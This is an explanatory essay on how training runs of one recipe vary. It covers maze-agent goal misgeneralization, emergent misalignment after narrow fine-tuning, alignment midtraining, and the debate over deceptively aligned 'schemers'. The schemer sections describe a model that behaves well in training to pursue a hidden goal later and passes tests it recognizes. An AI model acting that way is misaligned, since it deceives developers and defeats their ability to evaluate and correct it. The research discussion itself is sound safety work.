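When a tomato network relies on colour, the result is only wrong labels. An agent, meaning a model that takes actions, can learn the same kind of wrong rule and act on it. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent in a new environment competently pursues a goal that fitted its training but that its designers did not intend. In one example, an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. An agent that moved aimlessly in new levels would not count, because it would have lost its competence as well.

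### A thousand agents in a maze

In a well-known 2022 experiment, Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. It reliably went for the gem, as did agents trained with other seeds, so agents seemed to favour colour over shape. A natural explanation was that colour should be easier to learn, because an agent gets it directly from the pixels but has to work out shape.

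*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) trained over 1,000 agents to check this and tested them in more than ten million episodes. It used objects in pure colours and small mazes without dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. The new design also removed a flaw in the original mazes, where shrinking the image shown to the agent made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time.

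The researchers trained agents in groups of 100, changing only the seed, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. They recorded which object the agent reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needs about 4 steps and a random one about 96, so the step count shows whether an agent is still competent. Agents heading for one object also stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

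When choosing between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, so training more seeds alone would have confirmed the original explanation. That explanation failed when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents then preferred the line, while others trained with the same recipe still preferred the gem.

The new explanation depends on how computers store colour. The agent receives an image as three tables of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red table or the green one. On a black background, a green line is invisible in the red table, so an agent that relies on that table goes for the gem. In the green table, a green line looks the same as the yellow line from training, so an agent that relies on that table goes for the line. Nothing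 in the task favours one table over the other, so which one an agent relies on is arbitrary and can change with the seed.

Red and green lines gave very different results in the original mazes, probably because the textured backgrounds contained unequal amounts of the three colours. The results were much more alike on plain black backgrounds. When 100 new agents had to choose between a red line and a green one, they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference and presumably used both tables. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer green lines to red ones can barely see red lines, so they should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. They tended to do so, with an R² of 0.56 in a linear regression.

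That leaves nearly half the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape after all. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red table is useful. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in that table, so these agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. About half pursued the gem instead, and the researchers could not explain why. Perhaps some agents had learned to look for red without green.

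### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line in a maze. White appears in all three colour channels (red, green and blue), which leaves more ways to learn the task. They then gave each agent 11 different pairs of objects to choose between, with 1,000 mazes per pair. Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Two others seemed to ignore the blue channel, and another did worse than a random agent when both objects were pure red, green or blue lines.

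Agent-439's strong preference across 1,000 mazes is a real property of the agent, not luck in the testing, although the researchers searched for oddities in many ways and so were likely to find some. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, a population of 100 would contain none 82% of the time. The one-in-512 figure is itself rough, since a single case is compatible with any true frequency from about 0.005% to 1.1%.

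Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that large models may have similar outliers, but admit that nobody could afford to train enough of them to find out. They also warn that their mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn a general idea of shape, so agents trained in richer environments might show a real preference between colour and shape.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained language models on insecure computer code, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Later researchers produced this effect, known as emergent misalignment, with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Betley and colleagues' experiments was about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50%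 for GPT-4.1.

A misalignment rate of 20% could mean that every run produces a model that misbehaves a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of runs produce a model that always does. Distinguishing these cases requires a population of models, but papers on emergent misalignment seldom show how the rate varies between seeds. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, repeats its experiments with three seeds but gives only the mean.

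Other comparisons use one run per data set. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three fine-tuned models and collects 1,344 answers from each.

| Fine-tuning data | Models | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1 | 26.8% |
| Financial advice | 1 | 34.5% |
| Sports advice | 1 | 27.3% |

All three models are clearly misaligned, but one run each is not enough to establish that financial data cause more misalignment than medical data. If the misalignment rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, two models fine-tuned on the same data would differ by 7.7 points or more about 28% of the time.

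Models trained to misbehave on one topic can learn to misbehave in general, even though misbehaving only on that topic would fit the data just as well. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes two findings by Soligo and colleagues that may explain why. Models fine-tuned on different narrow data sets change in nearly the same internal direction, and misbehaving in general seems easier for the optimizer to learn than misbehaving on one topic. If so, nearly every run should end up broadly misaligned.

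In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several learning rate schedules. Some of these schedules repeatedly raise the rate, which might move a run to a different solution. They looked for any run that both fitted the training data better than another run and behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest such advantage in behavior was small and shrank as they scored more answers, so it was probably mostly measurement noise. This suggests that the broad solution is hard to avoid, at least for this model and data set. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different ones that all misbehave on unrelated questions.

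Fine-tuned models also misbehave much more on some questions than on others. Zhang and colleagues predicted 20 to 50% of this variation from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. Runs that start from one checkpoint may therefore misbehave on some of the same questions, much as Chang and colleagues' twins failed to refuse the same prompts.

Running more seeds does not protect against every error. In the experiments behind *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. The researchers later traced most of this effect to differences in response length in their data. When they equalized the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A hundred seeds would all have shown the quick recovery, because every run would have used the same flawed data.

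### Teaching a motive before post-training

Developers cannot give a model examples of good behaviour for every situation it will meet, so some try alignment midtraining. This continues pretraining on documents about the values the model should have, in the hope that these values will guide it where the later examples do not. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built an experiment in which the same examples were consistent with two different motives.

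The models work as dispatchers in a fictional port and choose crews for trading voyages. One set of midtraining documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, another describes dispatchers who minimize cost, and a control set is unrelated to dispatching. After general instruction training, every model learns the task from 8,192 examples. In the basic version, the right crew under the charter is always also the cheapest. The test uses cases where the two crews differ. The table gives results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights.

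| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents | Control documents | Profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% favour profit | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| 2% favour the charter | 92% | 77% | 38% |

(Share of test cases in which the model followed the charter.)

When the examples were ambiguous, midtraining largely determined the motive. But 164 examples that favoured profit undid the effect of 190 million tokens of midtraining. Baines and colleagues also describe a reversal in the other direction, although the model midtrained on profit still chose the cheapest crew (46%) more often than the charter's (38%).

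Each figure comes from 3,000 decisions by a single trained model, but the researchers repeated the comparison with other models and amounts of midtraining. Charter-following fell in each of ten such combinations, from between 18% and 90% after purely ambiguous examples to between 5% and 17% when 2% of the examples favoured profit. Chance differences between runs are therefore very unlikely to explain the main result.

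Smaller effects are less certain. The control models roughly show the noise, since they differ only by chance and in how much irrelevant text they were trained on. After ambiguous fine-tuning, four controls with 27 billion weights followed the charter in 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of cases, with no steady trend as the amount of text grew. In a separate test, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, and charter documents raised the same model's adherence to the other two from 26% to 37%. With only one run with the charter documents and one without, an 11-point rise could easily be chance. The rise from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air is harder to dismiss as chance.

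Baines and colleagues also repeated the last stage of training with several seeds, starting each time from the same midtrained models with 12 billion weights. This measures how much results vary by chance in the last stage, but not in midtraining. The repeats also used a smaller model and less midtraining than the main result, so the main result may vary by a different amount.

The choice of test also mattered, because testing the models only through conversation would have made them look uniform. The two charter-trained models that followed the charter 90% and 13% of the time gave very similar answers when the researchers asked about the charter's rules or whether they would put rules before profit.

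### Two pictures of training

Misgeneralization is more worrying when the model has a reason to look well behaved. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) considers a model that has its own goal and behaves well during training only so that it can pursue that goal later. Researchers call such a model deceptively aligned, or a schemer. In training it behaves exactly like a model that sincerely wants what its designers want, so the training data doesn't determine which of the two will result, and the outcome depends on other tendencies of the training process.

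Hubinger gives the example of a network that could tell two classes of object apart by colour or by shape, and says that gradient descent always finds the colour rule. The maze agents give some reason to doubt that it always does. He then describes two pictures of training. Under high path dependence, runs of one recipe can end in very different models, depending on what each happens to learn along the way. He cites the hundred BERTs and the erratic results of reinforcement learning as evidence for this picture. Under low path dependence, all runs converge on much the same simple solution, and here he cites grokking and the work of Mingard and colleagues on random weights. He leans slightly towards low path dependence.

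Under high path dependence, he argues that deception is likely because the route to it is short. The argument has five premises:

1. Training will become so demanding that any successful model must fully understand what its designers want.
2. Early on, a model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going right instead of getting the coin.
3. It comes to understand its own training before these substitutes become accurate, because understanding the world improves performance more than refining a goal does.
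4. Gradient descent could then redirect the model towards what the designers want, but this takes many small corrections, since there are many slightly wrong ways to identify what they want.
5. It could instead turn the substitute into a long-term goal. A model that wants coins for ever, and understands its training, will work out that it should cooperate for now. This is one small change, and it improves performance at once.

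Populations can test the second premise, and the coin and maze agents support it. They could also test the order of events in the third, if researchers saved checkpoints from many runs and could tell when a model first understands that it is in training. The last two premises concern models that can reason about their own training, so maze agents cannot provide evidence for or against them. A population of more capable models could, but only if researchers had a reliable way to recognize deception. The first premise is a forecast about future training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, adds that the route training takes may not matter if training in effect compares the finished kinds of model directly and favours one.

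For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger compares the finished models instead. A sincere model has to contain either a description of what its designers want or a correct way of finding out, and both get longer as the task gets more complicated. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, so a preference for short descriptions favours it. A preference for fast computation favours the sincere model, because a schemer has to work out each time that it should behave as its designers want. Carlsmith complains that discussions like this are often vague about what simplicity means and how gradient descent selects for it.

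### Is path dependence one property?

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, broke path dependence into eight questions that experiments could answer. Studies of model populations have now partly answered all eight, though mostly for small models and for behaviour unrelated to goals.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Do runs with different seeds differ? | Little on familiar inputs, often a lot on unfamiliar ones |
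| Do small changes to the recipe matter? | Sometimes: removing two smoothing features split an image classifier's runs into a fast and a slow route |
| Do runs fall into distinct clusters? | Sometimes: the hundred BERTs formed two |
| Do runs stay in their cluster? | Those near the centre did, but some others crossed over |
| Does a half-trained model predict the finished one? | Partly, and better as training goes on |
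| Do early interventions last? | Midtraining did until later examples contradicted it |
| Do early structures survive? | Some do, such as neurons that respond to a single class of image |
| Can a fixed rule predict the result without following the training? | Volume in weight space predicts much of it, but not the differences between optimizers |

Hebbar and Hubinger suspected that the answers would be correlated, as if there were a single "general factor" of path dependence. If so, when a run's early state determines its result, other runs should predict that result poorly, and vice versa. They left open whether this is true. The 50 language models that van der Wal and colleagues studied are a counterexample of sorts, since neither a model's own early answers nor those of other seeds predicted its final answers very well.

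The midtraining experiment also fits neither picture. When the last stage of training did not determine the motive, the result depended on what the model had read earlier, as under high path dependence. But a few examples that did determine the motive largely overrode the effect of the earlier reading. The same recipe can therefore look path-dependent or not, depending on whether the later data determine the motive.

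One reply to the post argued that path dependence probably varies from one training process to another, so it makes little sense to ask whether we live in a world of high or low path dependence. It also pointed out that low path dependence is hard to prove, since two models would have to be equivalent on practically every input. Hebbar and Hubinger had written that if early traits persist, developers can check a model halfway through training and correct it then. In that case, however, two companies with nearly identical recipes might get models with different goals, so a safety result from one would be weak evidence about the other.

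One of their proposed experiments seems quite feasible. It would test whether researchers can tell from an early checkpoint which goal a reinforcement learning agent will learn, in a setting where half of training runs produce the wrong one. The maze agents that split between red and green lines would suit this test, and each run takes only 40 minutes.

### Counting the schemers

Carlsmith believes that most arguments for expecting schemers depend on some form of counting. The basic argument is that many different goals could lead a model to scheme, while only a few specific goals would make it sincerely do what training rewards, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith himself relies on a looser version, that we should take the possibility seriously because there are "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer.

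Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples could give any answers to the other hundred million or so problems. Almost every function that fits the examples fails on the rest, so by the same reasoning the network should memorize and never generalize. Real networks do generalize, even though they can also express the functions that fail. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted all their training data but did no better than chance on new data, and these were often close in weight space to networks that generalized.

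They trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour one. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with an old puzzle about a circle and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on it. The puzzle is how likely a random line from edge to edge of the circle is to be longer than a side of the triangle. It has no answer until someone specifies how the line is drawn. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line at right angles to it, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

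In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Steven Byrnes objects that they count the wrong things. A count that allows for the larger volume of simple functions predicts that networks will generalize. He argues that the same count still favours schemers, because a specification that leaves the goal open is shorter than one that names helpfulness. The goal can be anything, since a capable schemer will perform well in training regardless. He accepts that the extra computation needed for deception counts against schemers, though perhaps only slightly.

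Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a model has a separate slot for its goal. In their view, a goal is a way of describing a pattern of behaviour, so there is nothing to count apart from the behaviour. They also expect networks to be biased against scheming, because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a chance to escape.

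For ordinary goals, researchers can sample a population of trained models instead of counting the possibilities. The circle puzzle lacks a sampling process, but here the model distribution provides one, and a researcher who trains a hundred agents is drawing from it directly. A count over weights is also well defined, and work on the volume hypothesis compared it with training for small networks. The results support the view that the training data does much to determine what a model learns. Another reply to Belrose and Pope mentions that the coin-collecting agent learned the intended goal once the designers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes, although countless other rules would have fitted those episodes. The 164 examples in the port experiment had a similarly large effect.

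Byrnes answers that agents like the coin collector cannot scheme, so they provide almost no evidence about models that can. Moving the coin during training works because an agent that merely goes right then gets a lower reward, and gradient descent corrects it. A schemer, by definition, also gives the right answer when the coin is moved, so those episodes can't distinguish it from a sincere model. In principle, a population could show whether gradient descent would ever build a schemer, because that is a question about the distribution of models it produces.

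In practice, the obstacles are the number of runs needed and the difficulty of detecting schemers. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less. Even if that estimate were about different seeds of a single training recipe, supporting it with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a schemer. The researchers might still have missed one, because a schemer that recognizes a test has a strong reason to pass it.

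## What can be learned when only one large model can be trained?

Three thousand training runs are feasible for a maze agent but not for a large language model. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained a language model with seven billion weights from scratch ten times. Each run took 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds on 256 A100 GPUs, or about 15,300 GPU-hours. Three thousand such runs would take 46 million GPU-hours, and the largest models are far bigger. Researchers who pretrain smaller models also often do only one run per recipe. Both *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) and *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) give cost as the reason.

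A researcher who can train only one large model can still train many small ones, finish the large run in several different ways, sample weights close to the trained model, or use the order in which the run saw its data. None of these methods samples from the distribution of models that the large training recipe would produce, so each gives only partial information about that distribution.

### Ten models with seven billion weights

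Madaan and colleagues trained ten models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the starting weights. The table gives some of their scores. The last column shows the uncertainty due to the limited number of questions, which anyone can calculate from a single model.

| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error from the questions |
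|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 points | 0.47 points |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 42.7% | 0.45 points | 0.42 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 points | 0.55 points |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 points | 2.03 points |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 points | 4.23 points |

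The last column gives an upper limit on the standard deviation between runs that independent mistakes on different questions can produce, as in Jordan's analysis of image classifiers. The spread on COPA looks large but could come entirely from luck on individual questions. The spread on BIG-Bench Hard is above the limit, so these ten models probably differ in real ability at such puzzles.

Madaan and colleagues recommend replacing right-or-wrong scores with smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to its answer. On HumanEval, a smoother measure raised the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation from about 7 to 124. But that ratio would also be high for a measure that hardly responds to anything. Comparing two recipes requires a measure that varies more between recipes than between seeds, and ten runs of one recipe cannot show which measures do. The experiment also used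 only ordinary benchmarks, whereas the largest differences in smaller populations appeared on unusual inputs.

### Choosing data with small models

Developers often try out a choice on small models and assume that the winner will also win at full size. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested this for the choice of pretraining text. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion weights, on 25 corpora with three seeds each. That made 1,050 models, including the 75 that Chang and colleagues later used, though the extra seeds at the smaller sizes stopped early. For each pair of corpora, the true winner was the one with the higher mean score over three seeds at the largest size. If y is that mean and ŷ is the small model's score, then

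decision accuracy = (pairs in which ŷ_A − ŷ_B and y_A − y_B have the same sign) / (all pairs)

For about 80% of pairs of corpora, models with 150 million weights correctly predicted which corpus would produce the better full-sized model on the average of ten benchmarks, compared with 50% for guessing. They used about 2% of the compute of a full-sized run. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so a developer who relied on these models would choose the worse corpus in about 60 of them.

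The result depended heavily on the benchmark. Small models could rank corpora by their scores on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained models of the full size did much better than guessing. Magnusson and colleagues explain part of this difference by noting that a ranking is reliable only where the spread between corpora is large compared with the noise between seeds. Small models solve almost no programming problems, so their accuracy on these was useless for ranking. Measuring the probability of the right answer instead raised decision accuracy to about 80%, but the same change did not help with two mathematics benchmarks.

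Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extending it to a larger size. None made better decisions between corpora than ranking them at one size with the same compute. Extending a curve could still, in principle, predict that a corpus that is behind at a small size will overtake another at a larger one, which a ranking at one size cannot do.

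### Do data affect small and large models alike?

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) compared losses instead of rankings. They trained models of several sizes on ten data sets, some from a single source such as Wikipedia and others chosen by data-selection methods. Then they correlated the small models' losses with those of models with 760 million weights. The correlation was generally high for models with 57 million weights, which used 175 times less compute. It could be high even on tests where the small models' answers were no better than guesses. With 40 million weights and 370 times less compute, the losses still correlated well on four of six tests but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, both question-answering tests.

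They trained one model for each data set and size, so they could not measure how much the seed matters. Independent noise in the small and large models would tend to weaken a correlation, which makes the high correlations more believable and may explain some of the low ones. However, ten data sets this different are an easy test. A small model might predict the effect of switching from Wikipedia to web pages but fail to rank two ways of filtering the same web pages, which is closer to the task in DataDecide.

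The effects of individual training examples also carried over between model sizes. In ImageNet classification, Khaddaj and colleagues estimated these effects from networks up to 1,000 times smaller than the target. The estimates predicted the large networks' losses with a rank correlation of at least 0.19, compared with 0.21 for estimates from the large networks themselves. The small networks' estimates were almost as good as the large networks', but neither set was accurate.

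All these results concern the average effect of the data. A hundred small models are a fair sample of the small recipe's runs, but the large recipe's runs may vary more or less. Both outliers van der Wal and colleagues found were models of the largest size, so anyone who had stopped at the next size down would have seen no failures in 40 runs.

Small models can also be more erratic. Some researchers begin pretraining with artificial text, such as nested brackets, hoping the model will then learn language faster. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated this three times with models of about 154 million weights, and in some identical set-ups one run improved while another got worse. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tested three seeds with three-billion-weight models, and the average benchmark score rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The two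 papers measured different things, so size may not fully explain the difference in consistency. Even in the larger models, the effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

### Repeating only the end

A developer can save most of the compute by going back to a late checkpoint and finishing the run several times. If y is a property of the finished model and c the checkpoint it started from, the variance of y over complete runs has two parts:

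Var(y) = E[Var(y | c)] + Var(E[y | c])

The first part is the variation among models that share a checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints. The second is the variation between checkpoints. Repeating the end of one run estimates the first part for only one value of c and gives no information about the second.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes such a repeat. The researchers took a model with 1.6 billion weights after 90% of its training and finished it three times on different text. The standard deviation was 0.1 points for the average over ten benchmarks and at most 0.9 points for any single benchmark. They offer this as a reference for the variance of their experiments, but the three models shared 90% of their training. When Magnusson and colleagues repeated whole runs at one billion weights, the standard deviation on most benchmarks reached as much as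 2 points for some corpora. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight complete runs with 1.3 billion weights, and the differences remained substantial when only the starting weights varied. Accuracy on HellaSwag was fairly stable across those runs, as Madaan and colleagues also found in theirs.

For some properties, nearly all the variance is between pretraining runs. Sellam and colleagues trained five pronoun-resolving models from each of their pretrained BERTs and averaged the gender-bias scores of each five. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11 across pretraining seeds, compared with the roughly 0.05 expected if pretraining had made no difference. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in jailbreak experiments. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for 67% of pairs of models that shared a pretraining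 run, but for only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. However, Chang and colleagues also cite a study showing that differences late in pretraining can matter. Copies of one model that differed only in the last 1% of pretraining refused different requests after identical post-training.

Repeating only a late stage of training is the right experiment for a developer who has already pretrained a model and plans to post-train it again, because the checkpoint is fixed. It can also correct overconfidence with little compute. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated only their fine-tuning, the variation between runs was about twice the error bar they would normally have reported for a limited set of questions. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the limits of such a repeat clear by describing its figures for one late stage as conditional on the shared starting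 model.

Another way to limit the number of training runs is to rerun only a few settings with the same seed. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) did so because testing every setting with several seeds was impractical, and the final losses differed by at most 0.0029. The paper calls this a check of repeatability, not of robustness to seeds. The difference between the two may be small, since Chang and colleagues' same-seed reruns drifted almost as far apart as runs with different seeds. The similar losses in *Variance-Adaptive Muon* don't show whether its reruns drifted apart in this way.

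### Sampling the weights near one model

Any trained network has neighbours, meaning slightly different weights that fit the data about as well. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, deals with models in which many changes to the weights leave the function as it was. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, used it to measure how much room there is around a network's weights w*. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears,

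V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a network with two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so dividing the tolerance by 16 also divides the area by 16. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and the same change only halves the area. A network with a lower coefficient is simpler in the sense that its weights need less precision.

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead sample from a probability distribution called the local posterior:

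p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here L is the training loss and n the number of training examples. The first term favours weights with a low loss, and β sets how strongly. The second keeps the samples close to w*, and γ sets how close. The sampling algorithm resembles training with added noise:

1. Start at w*.
2. Take a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch of examples.
3. Pull the weights slightly back towards w*.
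4. Add a little random noise to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, discard the early results and record the loss at the rest.

With β set to 1/ln n, the estimate of the coefficient is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

For 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600. If the samples' average loss is 0.02 higher than the trained network's loss, the estimate is about 92.

The estimates matched the known values for networks with up to 100 million weights whose layers only multiply and add, which are simple enough to have an exact theory. The true coefficient for an ordinary image classifier is unknown, but Lau and colleagues could still compare training settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of each step into the next) all gave lower coefficients and better test accuracy, even though most of the networks had fitted the training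 data completely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies the estimator to transformer language models, using a sampler that adapts the step size to each weight.

The pull towards w* keeps the sampled networks close to one solution, so they can't replace a population of fresh runs. The hundred BERTs, for example, ended up in two basins. If the tomato researcher sampled around a network that relies on colour, she would get more networks that rely on colour and would never learn that 30% of runs rely on shape. The noise also leaves the samples with a higher loss than a finished run would have.

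Removing the pull would not fix this. The samples would then come from a Bayesian posterior, which assigns probability to all possible weights according to how well they fit the data. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) treats this kind of learning as different from following gradient descent to its endpoint. In the theory's leading approximation, if two regions of weights fit the data equally well, the odds between them are n raised to the difference in their coefficients. With 50,000 examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of 50,000 to one. By the same approximation, a 70–30 split would require a difference of less than 0.08. Training may reach both regions often even when the posterior strongly favours one.

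Mingard and colleagues' work suggests that the two distributions are often similar on simple tasks, but how they relate in general is unknown. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) conjecture that most sudden changes during training correspond to shifts in the posterior, because the same loss landscape shapes both. One difficulty, they acknowledge, is that physicists speak of phase transitions in large collections of particles, while a training run is like a single particle. Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the post favourably, lists the link between ideal Bayesian learning and gradient descent as one of the theory's two missing pieces.

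### An experiment inside one run

A single training run can serve as an experiment if it goes through shuffled data once, because chance then decides which texts the model sees early, late or not at all. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used this to estimate memorization in one particular model without retraining it. Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores instead describe a training procedure.

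They borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Let Y_c(g) be the average log-probability that the model gives, at checkpoint c, to texts it trains on at step g, and Y_c(∞) the same for texts it never trains on. The estimated memorization is

[Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞)]

Suppose a model's score on one batch of texts rises by 30 from just before it trains on the batch to a later checkpoint, while its score on unseen texts rises by 20. The batch's score would have risen by 20 even if the model hadn't trained on it, so memorization accounts for the other 10.

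The method assumes that, without training on the batch, the batch's score would have risen as much as that of the unseen texts. It also assumes that training on the batch has no effect before it happens. Near-copies of a text elsewhere in the data could violate both assumptions, so Lesci and colleagues used versions of the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data.

They examined models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, using 14,300 training texts, 2,000 unseen texts and checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Larger models memorized more and retained it for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorization. Much of a text's initial effect faded, and at the end of the first pass through the data, the models had memorized the most recent texts best. The researchers suggest that developers who want to train on certain texts without the model memorizing them should place those texts early.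 The pattern in a model with 410 million weights was a good predictor of the pattern in the largest model.

Texts were randomly assigned to training steps, so the error bars from Lesci and colleagues cover the choice of texts but not the choice of seed. Similar patterns at several model sizes make it less likely that the results are an accident of one run, but they do not measure how much memorization would vary if the same model were trained again. The method also gives only averages for groups of texts, and studying a single text would require an attribution method that follows the run itself. Finally, the method works only for factors that varied randomly within a run. Each run had a single learning rate schedule, so the order of the data cannot be used to estimate the effect of a different one.

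### What one budget buys

Suppose a developer has enough compute for one training run like those of Madaan and colleagues, with seven billion weights and 210 billion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The same compute could train any one of the populations of smaller models below, which use model sizes and amounts of text from DataDecide. The last two columns use the earlier sample-size formulas, with half the runs for each recipe compared.

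| Size of model | Runs | 95% upper bound on a behaviour that no run shows | Difference between two recipes that the runs can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1 | 95% | None |
| 1 billion | 12 | 22% | 1.9 standard deviations |
| 300 million | 153 | 1.9% | 0.5 standard deviations |
| 150 million | 645 | 0.5% | 0.3 standard deviations |

If the developer is choosing between two corpora, the small models are the better use of the budget. More than 300 runs per corpus would show which is better at 150 million weights, unless the two are almost equal. The ranking could still change with size, and more runs at the same size would not reduce that risk. It would make sense to use part of the budget to train a few models with a billion weights and see whether the ranking holds.

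For learning whether runs sometimes fail, the 12 larger models may be more useful than the 645 small ones, even though they give a much weaker bound on the failure rate. A failure that begins only at a billion weights would not appear in any of the small runs. If only the seven-billion-weight model has an ability, the single large run is the only option that gives any evidence about it.

The large run is also necessary for a developer who intends to release that model. The developer can use it to estimate memorization with almost no extra training, provided they save checkpoints and hold back some text. Repeating the last 10% of training twice from the 90% checkpoint would add 20% to the training compute and show how much the results of that stage vary.

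A second complete run would double the training cost. If neither model showed a certain behaviour, the upper bound on that behaviour's probability would fall only from 95% to 78%. But if the recipe produced two kinds of model in a ratio of 70 to 30, the two runs would differ 42% of the time, and a single pair that differed would prove that the recipe does not determine the outcome.
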